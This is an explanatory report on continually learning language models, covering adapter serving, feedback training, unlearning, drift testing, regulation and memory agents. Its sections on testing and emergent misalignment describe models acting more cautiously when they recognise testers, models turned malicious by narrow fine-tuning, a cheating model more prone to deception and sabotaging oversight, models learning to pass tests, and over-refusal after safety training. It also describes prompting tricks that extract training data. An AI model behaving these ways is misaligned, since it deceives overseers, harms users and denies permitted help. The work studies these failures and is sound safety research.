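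At either ratio, training on one user's corrections costs little. Suppose someone makes 20 corrections a month, the company turns each into a 500-token example, and the trainer uses every example three times. Training on those 30,000 tokens would cost about 20 cents at $6.60 per million, the July price for the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, though testing each new adapter could easily cost more.

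### Answering many users at once

A GPU generates text one token at a time, and for every token it has to fetch the model's weights from its memory. Fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so the GPU can save time by using each fetch to serve many users. Chen and colleagues found that going from one request to 32 lengthened each step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, so the GPU produced 27 times as many tokens per second. For longer texts, each step went from 17 to 34 milliseconds, and the GPU produced 16 times as many. The company would lose this saving if every user had a full private copy of the weights.

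LoRA preserves most of it, because a layer's output splits into a shared part and a private part:

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The GPU computes Wx for all the users together. It then computes B(Ax) with each user's own adapter, which takes 262,144 multiplications instead of 67.1 million, and adds the two results.

S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those it needs for the current requests. Sheng and colleagues compared it with two simpler approaches, running a separate full copy of the model for each adapter and switching adapters between batches of requests. The table gives the number of requests Llama-7B completed per second on one 80 GB GPU.

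| Number of adapters | S-LoRA | Separate full copies | Switching adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5 per cent when the number of adapters rose from five to 2,000. The GPU can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so the number of adapters in use levels off even as the total grows.

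Punica works on the same principle. On a 70-billion-weight model spread over eight GPUs, it produced 441 to 446 tokens per second regardless of how requests were distributed among adapters. vLLM, a widely used system that at the time could not combine requests for different adapters, produced 21 to 25. Chen and colleagues filled the adapters with random numbers, so the test measured speed but not the quality of the answers. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single GPU.

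With a million users, the company would need many machines and would often have to move adapters between them. *Compress then Serve* (2024) found that constantly loading and unloading adapters slows a server down. It compressed the adapters and served more than 1,000 of them at 80 per cent of the base model's throughput. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) builds a common set of components from many adapters and stores only a few coefficients for each. In a test on 500 public adapters, this method used up to 96 times less memory with almost no loss of performance. Those adapters were not personal, and personal adapters may have less in common.

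### When the weights change during a conversation

As a model reads a conversation, the attention part of each layer computes two vectors for every token, called a key and a value. These are different from the keys and values that ROME edits. The server stores them in the key-value cache so the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for each new word. In the example model, the cache takes 2.6 MB per token, so 64 tokens of text use as much memory as the user's adapter. Many newer models have smaller keys and values.

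Adapters usually change the keys and values computed from a text, so two users with different adapters can't share a cache. The server then has to process the same system prompt separately for each user. *Improving the Serving Performance of Multi-LoRA Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the separate caches and the adapters compete for GPU memory. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that affect only the tokens after the point where they are activated, so many adapters can share the base model's cache of the earlier text.

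Updating a user's adapter also makes the cache of any open conversation out of date. The server can continue with a mixture of old and new results, or discard the cache and read the conversation again. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes reinforcement learning systems that take each approach. Training tolerates some mixing, but examples that are too old make the model learn less well.

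*LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both options by adapting only the model's last layer, so the caches of all earlier layers stay valid. For the last layer, the server stores Wx and Ax for each token. Training changes only B in the key and value adapters, so the server can compute the new keys and values from these stored results. On a model with 3 billion weights, re-reading 32,700 tokens took 919 milliseconds, while this method took 18 milliseconds.

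The method saves time only if updates are very frequent. In an 8,000-token conversation, it was worth using when the adapter changed at least once every 600 or so generated tokens. A company that updates adapters overnight can have the model re-read each conversation the next morning instead. The researchers also used random updates, so they don't know how much the model could learn from a user if only its last layer changed.

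### Learning from one user's feedback

A private adapter is trained on only one person's feedback, so it lacks the averaging across users that Cursor relies on. If that person rates flattering answers highly, no one else's ratings offset that preference.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tested how much a model can learn from a small number of attempts. The name stands for continual learning as a service. A developer connects an agent to it by changing one line of code, and the system then runs a continuous loop:

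1. One GPU runs the model and stores each attempt with a score from an automatic checker.
2. When the store holds at least 32 examples, a second GPU starts training a LoRA adapter on random batches of them.
3. The system loads the updated adapter into the running model.
4. After a set number of gradient steps, the system deletes an attempt, because the model that produced it is by then too different from the current one.

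In each of the test's 100 scenarios, Qwen3-8B had to obey the rules in its system prompt while another model tried up to three times to make it break one. The attacking model adjusted its approach after every failure. The table gives the percentage of attacks resisted, averaged over nine runs.

| Method | Scenarios not yet trained on | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 |
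| Earlier feedback in the context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 |

The self-distillation method resembles Cursor's training with hints, but its teacher, which reads the checker's feedback, is a slowly updated copy of the model. The first column measures general learning better because the model had trained on all the scenarios by the end.

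With self-distillation, reusing attempts raised the final score from 45.3 per cent, when the system kept each attempt for one gradient step, to 75.2 per cent, when it kept each for 50. REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning method, peaked at 25 steps and collapsed at 50.

These results are encouraging about how much data is needed, but the checker was a program that gave a clear verdict every time. In Kongsilp's simulation, the strict reader found about two usable lessons a day, so one user would need about seven weeks to supply 100. Fallah and colleagues trained one adapter on all the scenarios, using two expensive GPUs, and did not test separate adapters for different users. Feedback in the context may have worked poorly only on this task, since each scenario had new rules and old attacks were a poor guide to them.

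Thinking Machines' *Tinker* page reports a related result from Trajectory, a company that used self-distillation to train on feedback that arrives after the model has changed. With one attempt per task, the method raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on a test of professional work from 5 to 25 per cent.

In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) make up for the shortage of personal data by training a separate network on many users' histories to produce adapter weights. For a new user, the network reads the latest interactions, updates a compact record of the person's preferences and produces a new adapter without any gradient steps. The system stores 8.7 MB per user, however long the history. At 20,000 tokens of history, training an adapter in the ordinary way took over 100 times as much computation as WASP.

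On three classification tasks, such as tagging films the way a particular user would, the generated adapters averaged 74.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for individually trained adapters and 62.5 per cent for a model with the user's full history in its context. The differences were small on writing tasks. Xie and colleagues mostly tested tastes and writing style, so it is unclear whether a generated adapter would reliably store the new name of Halvern's function. A short note in the context could supply that name at lower cost.

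### What companies sell, and for how long

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop existing customers from starting new training jobs. They can keep using their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on January 14. According to the software company Tessl, Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offers it for Claude.

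Tinker's customers train adapters for open models and can download the results. Huynh, writing on the blog of Beam, which rents out GPUs, estimates that a typical small job of 50 million tokens on Qwen3-8B costs about $22 after the July price increase. By Huynh's estimate, the same job would cost $4.55 on a rented GPU kept fully busy. Businesses use such services mainly to train a model for a particular task, not to give each of their users separate weights.

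An adapter also depends on the exact model it was trained with, because B and A adjust a particular W. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, note that an old adapter often performs worse on an updated model. Their method reuses what the old adapter learned and gets a replacement ready up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested. Without such a method, the company would have to repeat each user's training after an update. Repeating a year's training for the user with 20 corrections a month would cost about $2.40, or $2.4 million for a million such users, and the company would have to keep all those corrections.

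### Deleting what the weights learned from a user

Some corrections contain private information, and language models can repeat their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some passages had appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues obtained more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200 by prompting it to repeat a single word forever.

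Both studies recovered text from the models' original training data, which the developers had not meant the models to recite. A trainer does want the model to memorise corrections. Training that stores Tomas Berg's name would also store his phone number if it appeared in the same example, and each replay would reinforce both. In a shared model, any other user might then be able to extract the number.

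The company could be certain of removing one person's data from shared weights only by returning to a checkpoint from before it used the data and repeating all the later training without it. Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, known as unlearning, which adjust the weights to suppress chosen information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several that are designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The treated models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 per cent, because the rounding erased many of the small changes that unlearning had made.

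In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, brief retraining brought back nearly all the answers that the model seemed to have lost. A company therefore can't prove it has deleted a phone number by showing that the model no longer gives the number.

The company can delete a user's private adapter, along with its backups and earlier checkpoints, without changing any other user's model. To remove a single example, it can train a new adapter on the user's remaining examples, which costs little but requires keeping them.

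This advantage depends on keeping personal data out of the shared parts of the system. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* proposes compressing adapters into common components. If a company does this, deleting one user's coefficients does not remove what that user's adapter contributed to the components. The network that writes WASP's adapters may likewise retain information about the people whose histories it was trained on.

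A private adapter also needs protection because anyone who obtains it can load it into the same base model and try to extract what it learned. Xie and colleagues suggest keeping the history and the adapter on the user's own device. They tested WASP with a 7-billion-weight model, which takes 14 GB at 2 bytes per weight. A 70-billion-weight model would not fit on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so its users would still have to trust the company with their adapters.

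## Testing a model that keeps changing

A company with a million private adapters would have a million slightly different models to test, and every update would change them again. Even one shared model is hard to test if it keeps learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns for six months from the suggestions its users accept, reject and correct.

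By then the test report may be wrong in several ways. Security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, so it can now explain more about how to exploit them. Other users have responded to refusals by saying they are security professionals. Many were telling the truth and were pleased when CodeBot then complied, so it now complies more readily with anyone who makes the same claim. CodeBot may also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and to answer them more cautiously than it answers customers. Ordinary updates can cause all of this without an attacker, because they can change the weights behind a refusal as easily as any others.

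CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how large or how fast such changes would be. But experiments on real models show that training on one subject can change behaviour on others.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and asserted that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning the emergence of behaviour that conflicts with human values. In their tests, training on secure code didn't cause it, nor did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o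 and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When then asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, so a product that learns only from numerical rewards could also become misaligned.

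The size of the effect varies a great deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that in nine open models Dickson trained on insecure code, only 0.68 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07 per cent without the training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in six open models. They used each original model's internal vectors to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the new training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment.

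Researchers also disagree about how easily a company could repair such a model. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw Qwen2.5-14B recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further bad advice could misalign the model again.

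All these experiments used far more harmful material than a company should find in its users' feedback. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. Below those levels, though, a model that tests well may still have changed.

### Faults that appear only under certain conditions

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to answer inside a Python template, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent. With only 20 per cent insecure code, it was still 22.3 per cent.

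The cue for misaligned answers can be a subject instead of a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Testers who know what went into an update can look for such faults by writing prompts that resemble the new data. This is harder when the data are billions of tokens of users' reactions.

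Kaplan found that the model's settings also matter. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked it 180 questions about whether it would take more resources, access or autonomy than a task needed. The table shows how far its rate of acceptable answers fell below that of a model trained only on correct advice, in percentage points.

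| Harmful share of the medical answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. A company that tests its model with reasoning on, then shortens or disables the reasoning to save money, could therefore release a model that performs much worse than it did in testing.

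### Forgetting how to refuse

An update can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data are harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as catastrophic forgetting, where refusing harmful requests is the old task that the model forgets. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked dangerous. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 school mathematics problems or 10,000 programming tasks, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

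They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several remedies from continual learning. Besides elastic weight consolidation (EWC), these included:

- Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal vectors on the new examples close to those of the old model.
- A-GEM, which computes a gradient on stored refusals and removes from each new step any part that would make them worse.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER), which replays stored refusals and penalises changes in the scores the model gives to possible next words. It resembles the replay with a KL penalty that Marek and colleagues used to protect general knowledge.

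| Method | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training (%) | Harmful requests answered after code training (%) | Mathematics problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 |

DER prevented nearly all the damage from mathematics training with only 250 stored safety examples, though the model scored about three points lower on the new skill. It also preserved safety best when the researchers replaced some of the mathematics with harmful requests and answers. With 20 per cent of the data poisoned, the model complied with 3.5 per cent of harmful requests under DER, 55.6 per cent under Learning without Forgetting and 83.3 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning.

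The protection made the model overcautious. After training on data that was 10 per cent poisoned, the DER model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. A CodeBot protected in this way might refuse requests from the security researchers it is meant to help. The experiment also tested only one update to a small model that had received one short round of safety training. Refusals in a commercial model may be harder to erase, but they would have to persist through many more updates.

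### How many questions a test needs

Suppose CodeBot refuses 90 per cent of a large set of harmful requests, and its developer wants to know whether an update has lowered this to 89 per cent. If the old and new versions each answer a separate random sample of requests, the two scores will differ by chance even if nothing has changed. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. For a score of p on n questions in each run, it is approximately

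standard error of the difference = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

A common rule is to report a change when the difference between two runs exceeds two standard errors, which happens by chance about 5 per cent of the time if the model has not changed. For a one-point fall to reach that threshold, the standard error must be half a point, which requires n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.005² = 7,200 questions per run.

Even with that many questions, a test would detect a real one-point fall only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured fall smaller than the real one as larger. An 80 per cent chance of detection takes about 14,100 questions per run, enough for a one-point fall to equal 2.8 standard errors, the figure Kaplan uses.

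*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that detecting a change in score takes fewer questions when both versions answer the same ones. Difficult questions then lower both scores, and only the answers that change between versions add noise to the comparison. Suppose 3 per cent of the answers go from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right. The score falls by one point, and about 3,900 questions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall.

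The questions also have to be independent. Six rewordings of one request are closer to one question than to six, and a tester who counts them separately will underestimate the error. Kaplan treated each group of six as a unit. With 30 groups, he could reliably detect falls of about 3 points with reasoning on and 8 with it off. His test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could have missed falls of 11 to 23 points. Inconsistent scoring by the AI judge caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise. Most of the rest came from the models, which answer differently each time, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

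### A thousand releases a year

A company that releases four versions a day, roughly as often as Cursor's five-hour loop allows, makes 1,460 releases a year. If it runs one test per release with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it can expect about 73 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. If it runs 20 independent tests per release, 64 per cent of harmless releases will raise at least one alarm, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

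The company can raise the threshold to about 3.4 standard errors, which would reduce the expected number of false alarms on a single test to one a year. It would then need more than twice as many questions to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point fall.

Small losses are harder to detect. Detecting a loss of 0.1 points takes 100 times as many questions as detecting a loss of one point, or 720,000 per run at two standard errors with separate samples. No company is likely to run such a test every six hours. But with a release every six hours, ten such losses in a row add up to a full point in two and a half days. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, every release can pass while the model steadily gets worse. The developer therefore also needs to compare each version with a fixed baseline.

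Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. Quality can decline gradually when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for software that diagnoses a disease. They scored the software on the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Their rule allowed a new version to be up to 5 points worse than the last approved one on one measure if it was better on the other. In one simulation, each update made the software 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Both measures therefore fell by 1.25 points every two updates, although the rule allowed each update.

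Comparing only with the original version can fail in a different way, by approving a version that is worse than the one it replaces. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the software was well above its original standard, nearly every version passed, so its quality rose and fell with the proposals. Feng and colleagues did better with rules that compare each candidate with all previously approved versions and limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period, though these rules can be slower to accept real improvements. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparisons to more than two models, which a developer would need for such a rule.

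The guarantees assume that the patients, or in CodeBot's case the users' requests, stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual corrections for repeated testing lose their guarantee when the data change. A baseline from January can't show how well a model handles a programming library released in March, so the developer has to add new questions while keeping enough old ones for comparison.

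### Containing the damage

Since tests before release will miss some faults, a company can give each version to a small share of users first and restore the previous checkpoint if something goes wrong. This works best for faults that are common and obvious. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance that it appears at all, and someone still has to recognise it. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't remove the faulty version's conversations from the training log, so the model may learn the same behaviour from them in the next update.

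The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several further measures, none of them fully developed. One is a drift limit, which triggers new tests when a model moves too far from the version that testers examined. KL divergence is an obvious way to measure this distance, but an average can hide a rare and serious change. Suppose an update drastically changes the model's behaviour on one prompt in 10,000, with a divergence of 2. This adds only 0.0002 to the average. A harmless change in tone with a divergence of 0.05 on every prompt adds 250 times as much. Average test scores have the same weakness. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score on seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

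A limit on how much each important behaviour may change would be more useful, but it has to allow for uncertainty. A result of "no significant change" may only mean that the test was too small. Kaplan therefore reports how large a change each test could have missed. A company could release a version only if that figure is below its limit, so a test with too few questions would block the release.

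Update logs, which record what a model learned and when, help trace a fault after someone finds it. If the company has kept all 1,460 of a year's checkpoints, it can test the middle one, discard the half of the year that can't contain the change, and repeat. This finds the responsible update in at most 11 tests, provided the fault appeared all at once and stayed. For a model the size of Composer 2, full copies of those checkpoints would take about 1.5 petabytes. A log detailed enough to explain each update also contains users' conversations, which some users may want deleted.

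Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that produce safe behaviour. Freezing the model and training only a LoRA adapter does not ensure this separation. Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment this way with an adapter of width 1.

Continuous monitoring avoids relying on one old report, but outside evaluators would need permanent access to the model, its updates and its training data. If test conversations enter the training data, the model may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer, so the developer has to keep those conversations out and replace any test questions that leak.

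### Checking the model's internal workings

Another approach is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour remain after an update. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's internal vectors into simpler features, many of which people can interpret. One feature was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved that model's answers.

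This feature became more active even when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, although the behavioural tests still found no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Kaplan similarly found that the internal readings of his reasoning model shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training data grew, even when its answers with reasoning on did not.

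A developer could run such checks on every update using fewer resources than thousands of test questions would, but would need to watch more than one feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour. The relevant features may also depend on the training data. Li and colleagues studied a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing an internal direction that they had associated with misalignment in that model lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent. When they instead removed a direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.28 per cent.

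Earlier work had linked sudden turns in an adapter's weights to misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that these turns did not reliably accompany it. Internal checks are therefore a promising early warning for known faults, but a check that finds nothing doesn't rule out a new one. The checks also require access to the weights or internal vectors, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

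### Rules for systems that change

European and American rules already allow some systems to change after approval, mainly by having developers describe the changes in advance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an assessment before a company can sell a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and a new assessment if the system is substantially modified. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider specified the changes to the system and its performance at the first assessment and in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

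A general coding assistant like CodeBot would not normally count as high-risk. The model behind it may still fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which require the provider to keep its technical documentation up to date. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. They suggest treating another company that modifies the model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Computation is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, since training on the 6,000 examples that misaligned GPT-4o would use far less than that.

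In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2019 that makers of medical software could get a plan for future changes approved along with the product. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal didn't specify how to decide which updates to accept under a plan. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan doesn't need a new application for each update.

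This approach suits a device with a narrow task and a measurable error rate, such as software that detects blocked blood vessels in brain scans. CodeBot's developer could commit to weekly updates on new programming libraries and specify the tests each update must pass. But the developer could not list unintended changes in advance, such as a greater tendency to accept anyone's claim to be a security professional.

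## Agents that learn from notes while their weights stay fixed

CodeBot's developer could avoid testing new weights every six hours by leaving the weights unchanged. The usual substitute for retraining is to save a correction as text and put it in the model's context when relevant. For single facts, this can work better than editing the weights. In Cohen and colleagues' test, putting a sentence stating the new fact in context beat ROME by 29 points on questions about the fact's consequences. But agents also have to choose tools, follow procedures and stop repeating their mistakes, and in 2026 several groups tested whether agents can learn to do these things from notes.

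### From a correction to a note

Suppose again that Halvern's engineer tells a coding agent that the company has renamed a function in its lift-control software. An agent with a memory deals with this in five steps:

1. Write. After the task, the model turns the exchange into a short rule, such as "When opening lift doors in Halvern's code, call release_doors, not open_doors."
2. Store. A database saves the rule, along with its source and a list of who may use it.
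3. Retrieve. During a later task, the agent searches the database for rules that bear on the request.
4. Read. The rule enters the context and influences the answer as any other text would.
5. Revise. If Halvern renames the function again, the system replaces the rule.

Simple search programs rank notes by the words they share with the request, and give rare words more weight. Other programs compare vectors that represent the meanings of the request and each note.

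Anyone at Halvern can open the note and see what the agent has learned, which nobody can do with a gradient step. Access rules can limit the note to Halvern's engineers, or to one of them, without training separate weights for each person. If the note is wrong, deleting it removes its influence from every later conversation. Deletion is harder when the system merges similar notes or summarises a group of them, because the new notes may repeat what the old one contained. Notes are plain text, so an intruder who reaches the database can read them.

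Notes can change an agent's behaviour even when its weights stay fixed. A note that Halvern's staff are security professionals could make CodeBot more willing to explain how to exploit a vulnerability. Testers who examined CodeBot with an empty memory would not have seen this.

### A bank agent that writes rules for itself

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system on 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the system. The tasks come from τ-bench, which is related to the benchmark Kongsilp used. In each task, an agent talks to a customer, played by GPT-5.2, and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. To find the bank's rules, it has to search about 700 documents. The best published success rates are around 25 per cent. Even when researchers put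 the relevant documents straight into the context, the best models reached only about 40 per cent.

One agent could search the documents but had no memory, so it started every attempt afresh. A second was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The two agents with a memory then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". Neither of them could save notes during a conversation, so they could not store a confident mistake before learning whether the attempt had succeeded. After a failure, the second agent could record what to avoid but could not guess at the right action.

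Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once in each of four rounds. The researchers used Mistral Large, an open model, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. They also had each model read the notes the other had written from right answers, without adding notes of its own.

| Model | Notes available | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
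| Mistral Large | Its own, from right answers | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Sonnet's | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from right answers | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's | 31.4% | 46 |

Mistral and Sonnet improved between rounds as their notes accumulated, and neither improved without notes. With right answers, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48.

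Despite these large relative gains, Mistral still failed 74 of the 97 tasks in the fourth round and Sonnet failed 49, although each agent had by then received the right answer to every task it had ever failed. A note helps only if the agent searches for it, finds it, recognises that it applies and carries out every step correctly. Mistral also failed some tasks it had already solved. After solving a task, it solved it again in the next round 88 per cent of the time with notes from verdicts, but only 65 per cent with notes from right answers. The second figure may be lower because right answers helped the agent solve harder tasks, which it could not have solved from verdicts alone.

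The notes also helped much more with repeated tasks than with new ones. During the first round, the memory filled with rules from earlier tasks, but agents with a memory did little better in that round than agents without one. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule.

The researchers argue that the system did more than store the answers to a test and retake it. They point out that the simulated customers behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognise the situation, and that the notes were general enough to help another model. Sonnet, while writing its own notes, had solved 49 tasks that Mistral had never solved without notes. On these, Sonnet's notes raised Mistral's success rate from zero to about 31 per cent. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, even compared with its own fourth round. This is good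 evidence that the notes contained usable knowledge, though it doesn't show that they would help with a kind of task neither model had met.

A conventional reliability score would not have shown any of the learning. τ-bench's strictest measure counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts, so a task that the agent fails once and then masters scores zero. All three Mistral agents scored 3.1 per cent on that measure.

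Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct. Kongsilp's simulated customers sometimes thanked an agent that had done nothing. If the bank had counted such thanks as success, the agent would have recorded a failed method as one that works.

### Which changes a prompt can absorb

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, which includes the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, compares eight ways of updating a model under different kinds of change. A model may face new tasks, or its task may stay the same while the world changes. In the second case, separate facts can change, slow trends can develop, or the agent's own actions can alter the situation it faces next.

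Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best. ACE keeps a list of advice, called a playbook, and edits it item by item. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off.

| What changed | Rewriting the prompt or playbook | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The task: using tools, then finance, then biology | Learned finance quickly, then lost it | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score on all three |
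| Separate facts in Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts, with some loss of old ones | Reinforcement learning gained a little; self-distillation damaged old facts |
| Slow trends in company reports | Became worse at predicting later years | Self-distillation improved; reinforcement learning became worse |
| The agent's own actions in an email program | Improved | Improved |

Neither GEPA nor ACE worked well on the company reports. The model read companies' annual filings, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Each filing is only weak evidence, so the model has to combine a great many of them. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice about analysing companies, and its predictions for future years got worse. Self-distillation, which trains the weights, raised accuracy on future years from about 50 per cent to about 62. But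 training the weights was not enough in itself, because reinforcement learning also trains them and did poorly with the noisy rewards.

The email test used tasks in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its rate from zero to 40.0 per cent. The two models differ too much for these results to show which method is better, and both models' success rates remained close to zero on ten-step tasks.

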